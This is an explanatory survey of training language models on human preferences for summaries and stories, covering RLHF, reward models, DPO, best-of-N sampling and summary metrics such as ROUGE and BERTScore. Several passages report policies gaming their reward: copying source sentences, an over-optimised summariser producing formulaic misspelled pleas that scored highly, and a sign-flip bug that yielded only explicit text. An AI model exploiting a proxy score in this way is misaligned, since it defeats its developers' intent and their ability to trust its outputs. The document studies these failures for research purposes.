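# Training language models on human preferences for summaries and creative writing, and choosing the metrics of quality

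## What is preference-based alignment, and why are summaries and stories hard cases for it?

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more texts is better. Developers use it for qualities they can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as clarity, tact or a satisfying ending. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most people first encountered in ChatGPT. Preference-based alignment is now one of several stages in making a commercial model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it after a stage in which the model imitates worked examples and before a newer stage of training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

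Summaries and stories were among the first kinds of text that researchers trained models to write this way. They are still hard cases because nobody can mark a story right or wrong, and a summary can be marked that way only in part.

### From pairs of texts to a score

The usual procedure starts with supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a model already trained to predict text from a very large body of writing and trains it further on examples of the task done well, such as posts with their summaries or prompts with finished stories. This teaches the model the form of the task, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate the poor examples in the dataset along with the good ones.

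The next step is to collect preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two outputs for the same input, and a person marks the one they prefer. The method relies on comparing being easier than writing. Many people who could not write a good sonnet can tell which of two is worse. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Most developers then record only which output was preferred and discard the strength of the preference. They also try to collect pairs written by the model in training or a closely related one because, as Lambert notes, different models have different tendencies.

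No one can ask a person about every draft that a model produces during training, so the developer fits a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers text A to text B as the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

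$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If summary A has a reward of 1.2 and summary B a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that a person picks A is about 0.69. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and you can't judge whether a text is good from a score of 1.2 alone. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

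To fit the reward model, the developer minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose A. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.17 and the correction to the two rewards is more than twice as strong.

The formula assumes that one score per text is enough to describe preferences. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of single scores can reproduce that cycle. The Bradley-Terry model also does not distinguish between indecision and disagreement among readers, which matters a good deal for creative writing. A probability of 0.69 can mean that every reader wavers between A and B, or that 69 readers in a hundred firmly prefer A while 31 just as firmly prefer B.

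### Training the policy, and the penalty for drifting

Once the reward model is ready, training turns to the language model itself, which researchers at this stage call the policy. The policy writes a text, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring texts become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this for a million summaries. The objective almost always includes a second term:

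$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the text that the policy π writes, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average, over texts the policy writes, of the logarithm of each text's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the frozen copy. The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

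The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text that people compared. The reward model was trained only on such text, so its scores for very different text may be worthless. The penalty also discourages the policy from always writing in the same high-scoring way.

If the policy is twenty times as likely as the original model to produce a summary with a reward of 1.2, the penalty with β at 0.05 is 0.15, because the logarithm of 20 is about 3. That leaves a net reward of 1.05. Stiennon and colleagues used this β in their main runs, and their larger model ended with a KL divergence of 14. The average penalty was therefore 0.7, and the policy typically gave its own summaries about 1.2 million times the probability that the original model gave them. Over the forty-odd tokens (words and word fragments) of a summary, that is a factor of about 1.4 per token.

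Small changes in β have large effects. In three runs of the smaller model against one reward model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold. According to Lambert, the KL penalty was still the most popular restraint in 2026. It limits how far a policy can follow a mistaken score but does not correct the score.

### Two simpler routes

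Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the penalised objective. The ideal policy multiplies each text's probability under the frozen copy by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β at 0.35, a reward advantage of 0.8 multiplies a text's relative odds by about ten. With β at 0.05, it multiplies them by nearly nine million, though an actual training run may not reach that ratio.

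Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of a text equals β times the logarithm of its probability ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is a sum over every possible text, so computing it is hopeless, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two texts for the same prompt, and in the difference the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

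$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where *y<sub>c</sub>* is the chosen text and *y<sub>r</sub>* the rejected one. At the start the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so the implied probability of the human choice is 0.5. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training doubles the probability of the chosen text and halves that of the rejected one. The implied probability rises only to about 0.53, so there is still plenty of push left in the pair.

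The loss depends only on the gap, so both probabilities can fall during training as long as the rejected text's falls further. Lambert reports that this often happens, which means a policy can become less likely to write the story that people preferred. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries, with models of up to six billion parameters, but Lambert judges from later comparisons that it performs slightly worse. Developers still use it widely because it is much simpler to run. They don't need a reward model, but they do need the same preference pairs and make the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

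Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The model writes N drafts, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The effective drift is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.2 for 8 drafts, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512. Even 512 drafts produce much less drift than reinforcement learning did in the two main runs of Stiennon and colleagues, which ended at 14 and 18. The drawback is that the model has to write N drafts for every request. A developer can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the winning drafts, a procedure called rejection sampling.

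### Judges, rubrics and proxies

The score can also come from an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade a text or compare two. One well-known prompt, which Lambert reprints, instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, ignore the order and length of the answers, give a brief explanation and then name a winner. A judge may not follow such instructions. In *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored pairs of creative texts, with each pair shown in both orders, and gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time.

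Model judges are popular anyway because their labels are much cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but biased. Bias is the greater worry for training because noise tends to average out over thousands of pairs and a steady bias does not.

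A judge can go by general impression or by a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. One rubric in Lambert's book is for grading answers to a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. It requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and it requires that the answer convey intrigue. It lists both as hard rules, although intrigue, unlike the number of artefacts, is a matter of taste. Breaking a judgement into parts makes it easier to inspect, but some of the parts still require judgement. Rubrics can also be used for tasks with a known answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats such a task as a rubric with a single criterion, whether the output matches that answer.

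Reward models, judges, rubric scores and the metrics researchers use to evaluate finished models are all proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the quality they really want. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, since both score how good a text is, and that the researchers who build them mostly don't read each other's work.

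They do differ in use because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A policy in training shifts towards whatever scores well, including texts that score well by mistake. If this continues until the score rises while the quality falls, the policy is over-optimised. An over-optimised policy scores well even on new prompts, because the score measures the wrong thing. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

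### What can be checked

Some tasks hardly need a proxy. The only correct answer to 17 times 24 is 408. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and although the tests may miss a bug, the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For tasks like these, Jia and colleagues define the whole reward as plus one if the answer matches and minus one if it does not. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, says that the vast majority of real-world tasks can't be graded by a programmed check.

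Readers can check a summary against its source only in part. Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who wants advice about his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The human-written summary calls it a first date after three years in a relationship and describes him as terrified. A model's summary mentions the first date, the cycling and the request for tips, and describes him as a bit nervous and excited. The post shows that "terrified" goes too far, because he wrote that he was nervous, excited and a bit scared. But it doesn't show whether a summary of fewer than 48 tokens should mention the bicycle. Many different summaries would do, and choosing among them means deciding which details matter.

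People disagree about which summary is better even with the post in front of them. The researchers in that project agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons in one sample, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the increase may come from colleagues giving way to each other, but it suggests that a fair part of the disagreement over summaries comes from one reader noticing things another missed.

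A story has far fewer clear faults to point to than a summary does, because invented details, which are errors in a summary, are essential to a story. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One answered in neat rhyming couplets, and the other played on the idea that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. Lambert prints both poems and asks which is better. He contrasts that question with one that has a factual answer, who is president of the United States. A prompt can add a condition that a program could check, such as starting every sentence with the letter g, but a poem may meet it and still be dull.

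### What people choose, what scores well and what helps

Suppose one summary of a landlord's letter is smooth and friendly but omits the rent's due date, while another is clumsy but includes it. A labeller in a hurry picks the smooth one, a reward model trained on many such picks gives it the higher score, and a tenant who reads only that summary pays late. The labeller's choice, the model's score and how well the summary serves the reader are different things, and measuring one gives at best indirect evidence about the others.

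A choice between two texts shows only which one the labeller preferred. Lambert stresses that the chosen text is often not correct, and both texts may be bad. A model trained on a limited sample of these choices then scores texts by predicting which ones people would choose. Whether a text serves its reader depends on what the reader needs it for, which the labeller may not know.

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the original post to someone who can read only the summary. Their labellers, however, had to read the post to compare summaries, and a person who knows the post can fill a gap in a summary without noticing. The team therefore asked labellers to write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. A similar exercise is harder to devise for fiction. A reader may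 want to be amused for ten minutes, to be surprised, or to remember the story a year later, and a quick comparison of two drafts is poor evidence of whether a story will be remembered.

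## What happened when models were first trained on people's choices between summaries?

OpenAI ran the two founding experiments on summaries, in 2019 and 2020. In the first, the trained model won nearly every vote against human writers by copying sentences from the source. The model in the second largely avoided copying, and the researchers also measured what happens when a model is optimized too strongly for a reward model's score.

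### A model that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model that year. Labellers hired through Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four possible outputs. Offering four outputs instead of two gave more information each time a labeller read a long article. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices, then used it to fine-tune GPT-2 through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

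Researchers first tried the method on style. Given a few lines of fiction, the model had to write a 24-token continuation that was cheerful or, in another version, vividly descriptive. Five thousand human choices were enough for labellers to prefer the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. They preferred these 77% of the time to continuations from a model trained on the scores of an automatic classifier that distinguished positive from negative Amazon reviews.

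Training models to summarize used 60,000 human choices between summaries. The texts were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose authors had added a summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Labellers preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, which the researchers found worrying. Only a program that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the trained model, with 55% of the votes on Reddit and 60% on news.

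The trained model, too, had learned to copy from the source. The table shows the share of summary sentences that do not appear in the source and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate. Both measurements come from OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

| Model | New sentences, news | Accurate, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit |
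|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 91.7% | 6 | 96.3% | 6 |
| Trained to imitate human summaries | 83.6% | 19 | 96.9% | 8 |
| Trained on labellers' choices | 2.5% | 29 | 29.0% | 26 |
| Imitation first, then choices | 69.6% | 20 | 94.0% | 11 |

Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the gap between 29 and 19 is too large to be luck. A sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. The model that imitated human summaries paraphrased instead, and often swapped names or joined sentences that did not belong together.

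The model was somewhat selective in what it copied. On news, it opened with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with a label such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues did not credit their reward model for this, because GPT-2 also skipped such openings without the preference training.

### Why labellers chose the copies

The instructions told labellers to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text, and did not mention copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally before it was trained on labellers' choices. On this account, labellers were following the instructions when they picked the copied summaries, which were accurate, and training on those choices made copying more frequent.

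The other explanation is that labellers picked copied summaries to get through the queue faster. Anyone can check in seconds whether a summary repeats the article, while checking a paraphrase means reading the article properly. Ziegler and colleagues thought something like this had to be going on, because the labellers also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries that the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

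Agreement rates on the Reddit task also suggest that labellers shared a shortcut, since they agreed with each other more than with the researchers. Two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%, compared with 25% by chance. But on the cheerful continuations, two labellers agreed 38% of the time, and a labeller and a researcher 44%. The margins of error for the mixed pairs are around five points, so this is only weak evidence.

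Labellers may have had better reasons for preferring the first three sentences of a news article than the researchers allowed. When Stiennon and colleagues saw the same preference a year later, they went through 143 comparisons by hand. In 20 of them, the labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references in this dataset are highlights from the news sites, often written for people who have already seen the headline.

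In a well-known accident during the 2019 project's work on cheerful continuations, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers liked least. This would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural English. Because the labelling instructions treated sexually explicit text as strongly negative, whatever its mood, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to halt training, much as a Toyota worker can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

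### Closer work with the labellers

Ziegler and colleagues had collected labels while training ran, with about half an hour between the model writing a text and a label coming back. Careful checking was hard at that speed, and by the time anyone spotted a careless labeller, some of their bad labels had already been used to train the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches instead. They sent out a large set of summary pairs, checked the labels that came back, retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, and then trained a new policy to supply summaries for later batches.

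The researchers also spent far more time on the labellers. Recruits went through paid training in which, for some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

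In a sample of pairs from one model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. Labellers were choosing between two summaries, not four, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 38% from 2019. The estimate for the whole training set is lower, at 73%. A majority vote of three labellers would have been more reliable, but the team usually bought one label per pair and spent the money on more pairs. They collected 64,832 comparisons, all on Reddit posts, more than half of which came from a single forum about relationships.

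Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times larger, and about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons. Copying did not return, since the overlap between summary and post, by a measure based on runs of word pairs, was 46% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the supervised model of the same size.

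It is hard to say how much of this was due to better labelling, because the team also used larger models and started from one that already imitated human summaries, which had reduced copying in 2019 too. The best evidence that better labelling helped is the change in how labellers rated copied text. In 2019 they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the author's own summary 97% of the time. In 2020, sentences taken from the top of the post scored poorly. The researchers had filtered out some bad posts and summaries by then, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

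Labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. If the same labellers had spent those hours writing good summaries, imitation might have done much better. Testing this would help anyone deciding how to spend a labelling budget. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say they could not afford to run the test.

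### Four ratings and the matter of length

To see where the improvement lay, the team had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on four axes:

- coverage, meaning how much of the important information in the post the summary contains
- accuracy, where a single unsupported detail, however small, limits the score to 5
- coherence, meaning how easy the summary is to read on its own
- overall quality.

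The models trained on comparisons did better on all four measures of quality, most clearly on coverage. Labellers gave the larger model a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

A longer summary can cover more, and the trained models wrote close to the 48-token limit, so labellers may have preferred their summaries partly for their length. To estimate the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted labellers' choices from which model had written each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. They set that logarithm to zero to estimate what labellers would choose if the lengths were equal. With this correction, the larger model's win rate against the references fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of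 its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. The team asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred it 89% of the time, and so did other human judges. When the edit made the summary shorter, the judges preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper reports both figures). Training a policy against this score therefore slightly rewards it for including words that readers would cut.

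In other tests, the larger reward model detected 97% of summaries in which the people had swapped roles. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model wrongly scored the version with the question higher about two times in three, probably because so many of its training posts ended in a request for advice.

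The Reddit-trained models also wrote respectable news summaries without any training on news. The larger one averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality. A model of the same size trained on news summaries averaged 5.40, and its summaries were nearly twice as long. The article's first three sentences, used as a summary, scored 6.23, higher than any model in the test.

### Pushing too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased, labellers liked them less and less even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

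The example policy from the far end of this curve had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 and 18 in the main runs. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics includes the complaint that he is "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise" and ends with a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a rent dispute follow nearly the same pattern, down to the misspellings, though the topic of each post is still recognisable. Presumably a complaint, a list of consequences and a plea had each earned a little extra reward in ordinary summaries, and the policy had learned to write nothing else.

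Older automatic metrics fail in the same way. ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. The team had a supervised model write up to 2,048 summaries per post, then selected the one with the highest score, using either ROUGE or their reward models. Quality stopped rising earlier, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE.

ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' choices about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the larger model trained on comparisons. The reward model matched their choices on 62% of those latter pairs, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other.

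### A law for where the peak lies

Tracing such a curve with human judges is expensive because every point needs new votes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold standard and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used its choices between pairs of texts to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and measured how the gold-standard model scored the results. The prompts were general instructions to an assistant, not posts to summarise.

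Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold score *R*, measured from zero at the start, followed one formula for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how quickly optimisation improves results at first, and β (which is not the KL coefficient) sets how strongly the damage from optimisation builds up. Both numbers depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-N after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then held for up to 60,000.

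The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-N that is at *d* = α/2β. For reinforcement learning it is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score equals β*d*. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.5 for a run of reinforcement learning. The peak then lies at *d* = *e*, or about 2.7, which is a KL divergence of 7.4. A larger reward model has a smaller β, while α stays almost the same. With β at 0.4 the peak moves out to a divergence of 20. These are invented values, chosen to show the shape of the curve:

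| KL divergence | 4 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score, β = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Gold score, β = 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

In the first row, training to a divergence of 55 erases all the gains, and training further leaves the policy worse than when it started. For best-of-N, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best number of drafts is about 147. With 22,000 drafts, the gold score is a quarter below its peak, although the winning draft's proxy score is higher than it was with 147.

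Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to texts unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may well be better within the usual range of lengths, but the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer ones after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, true quality would rise half as much as the score rather than drop.

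They also found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score for a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Fresh labels look more promising. If training covers the same distance in *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and α and β stay the same from round to round, the formula adds β*d* log *k* to the final score. At a divergence of 25 with β at 0.5, splitting the run into two rounds adds 1.7, which is more than the peak score in the first row of the table. The researchers derived this result but did not test it. It is consistent with the decision in 2020 to collect labels in batches.

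The gold standard is itself a model, and its scores are not always sensible. One test prompt was a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy's top choice from ten drafts was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. Its top choice from 30,000 drafts was an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want, and that gap was the whole problem with the copied summaries of 2019.

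### Easy choices and hard ones

Labellers disagree on many pairs, so one option is to keep only the pairs on which they agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. Among the pairs with many votes, one about a road trip split the labellers 11 to 11, while for another, about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same summary.

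Four reward models, each with 13 billion parameters, were trained on different sets of 2,000 comparisons. One set contained the comparisons with the highest agreement, one those with the lowest, one a balanced range of agreement, and one a random selection. The model trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst at predicting choices on unseen pairs, and the model trained on the balanced set was the best.

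The reward models picked up different qualities depending on their training data. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For factual consistency with the source, the model trained on the high-agreement set did best, at 0.75, while the one trained on the balanced set reached only 0.35. The balanced set led by 0.74 to 0.51 for choosing the important content, and it also led on structure. One plausible explanation is that people easily agree about invented facts, so unanimous pairs teach a reward model to catch errors, while pairs that split people carry more of the information about what to include and how to arrange it. A developer who discards the disputed pairs may lose some of that information about content and structure.

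They then trained a small summariser against each reward model. The balanced set gave the best results before over-optimisation began, and the low-agreement set gave the worst. These results are weak evidence because ROUGE was the only measure of the summaries. The random set also closely resembled the balanced one, so skipping the filtering gives most of the benefit.

### The same data in 2025 and 2026

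Researchers still train on the Reddit comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) uses them to study why reinforcement learning helps, including in a version of the task that limits summaries to two words. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), two models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning beat their supervised starting points in 64% to 70% of comparisons, a result in the same direction as the main result from 2020.

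GPT-4 and a reward model, rather than people, judged those comparisons. This is much cheaper than hiring and training labellers, but it brings back the old problem with length, now in the judge. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that tries to offset its GPT judge's preference for long answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still measures success by how often GPT-4 prefers a model's summary to the original one from Reddit, which a model with 1.3 billion parameters was already beating in 2020. A high win rate on this test is therefore weak evidence that a summariser is good by current standards.

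Over-optimisation has persisted through several changes of method. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* describes dialogue experiments in which policies collapsed into repeating high-reward tokens when the reward model had become overconfident, with or without a KL penalty.

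In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) still list this kind of exploitation as one of the method's two basic unsolved problems. They argue that the usual penalty keeps the policy too close to its starting point, and they replace the fixed reference with a blend of the original model and the current policy. On a dialogue task, a model judge preferred the resulting model's responses to those from standard training about 60% of the time.

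The law itself has gained a term for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons on general prompts. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. Once data is the limit, going from 60,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises the ceiling by only about 10%. That is in keeping with what Stiennon and colleagues saw on Reddit, where doubling the data made the reward model only about one percentage point more accurate. In the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, as in those of 2022, the comparisons come from a model that counts as the truth by definition. With human labellers, ten times as many comparisons would not help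 if they still picked the copied sentence because it was quick to check.

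## Which metrics stand in for the quality of a summary, and do they match what readers need?

Collecting human votes takes days or weeks, but a developer may want to score a new version of a summariser every few hours. Most scoring therefore uses quality metrics, which automatically give a text a numerical score. The main ones for summaries count shared words, compare embeddings or use a language model's grade. Researchers routinely check whether these scores correlate with people's ratings, but much less often whether a high-scoring summary helps its readers.

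### Counting shared words

ROUGE dates from 2004 and compares a summary with a reference summary. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words that the two have in common. Dividing the count by the length of the summary gives precision *P*, dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall *R*, and researchers usually report the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Take the reference "The council rejected the plan on Monday". The false summary "The council approved the plan on Monday" matches six of its seven words, so precision, recall and F1 all come to 0.86. "Councillors voted it down" is true but matches none, so it scores zero. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, ignoring any words in between. Neither helps in this case:

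| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the plan on Monday | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| The plan rejected the council on Monday | No | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Councillors voted it down | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A second reference that read "Councillors voted down the plan" would raise the true summary's score, but few datasets have more than one reference per text. The problem also grows as models get better at paraphrasing. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) cites a case from 2022 in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of older specialised models, although GPT-3 scored much lower on the automatic metrics.

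### Comparing embeddings

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. Tokens with similar uses get similar lists. For each token in the reference, BERTScore finds the closest token in the summary, measures the closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and averages the results:

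$$R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\cos(y_i, \hat{y}_j)$$

The *y<sub>i</sub>* are the embeddings of the reference's tokens, and the *ŷ<sub>j</sub>* are the embeddings of the summary's tokens. Precision works the same way with the two texts swapped. "Councillors voted it down" now gets some credit, since "Councillors" is close to "council". But "approved" is also close to "rejected", because the two words appear in similar sentences, and the other six words match almost perfectly, so the false summary very probably still scores higher.

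A simpler method gives each whole text a single embedding, so a developer can compare a summary directly with its source and doesn't need a reference summary. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons from 2020 by always picking the summary more similar to the post. The best embedding model agreed with the labellers' choices 71.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% for ROUGE and 50% for guessing. In one sample, the labellers had agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77% of the time, so the embedding model came close to the level of agreement between people.

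Summary length may partly explain these results. The labellers leaned towards longer summaries, and a longer summary will usually have an embedding closer to the post's. Length also largely determines the Levenshtein ratio between a short summary and a long post, because the ratio depends on how many single-character edits turn one text into the other. The ratio matched the labellers' preference 61.1% of the time, more often than ROUGE did.

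The same embedding model does less well at predicting ratings. Its scores correlate at 0.39 with overall quality, 0.26 with accuracy and 0.19 with coherence. Goel and colleagues report the 0.39 as 0.694, on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation, so the correlations in their table look stronger than they are.

### Asking a language model for a grade

An LLM judge can also grade a summary without a reference. The prompt contains the definition of a criterion, a scale from 1 to 5, the summary, and usually the source article. Researchers often average the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each as its next token, instead of having the judge write an answer. A judge that puts 10% on 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5 gives a grade of 4.2.

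The usual criteria come from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 articles:

- coherence, meaning that the sentences connect logically and are easy to follow
- consistency, meaning that nothing contradicts the source (other projects call this accuracy)
- fluency, meaning that each sentence is well formed
- relevance, meaning that the summary keeps the important content, much like coverage in OpenAI's ratings.

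Three experts in summarisation research and five crowdworkers graded every summary in SummEval on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. These grades make SummEval useful for meta-evaluation, which means testing a metric against human ratings.

### How to test a metric

Suppose that *J* systems each summarise *N* articles. Let *x<sub>i</sub><sup>j</sup>* be the metric's score for system *j*'s summary of article *i*, and *z<sub>i</sub><sup>j</sup>* the human rating of that summary. A system-level test averages each system's scores over all the articles and correlates the *J* averages:

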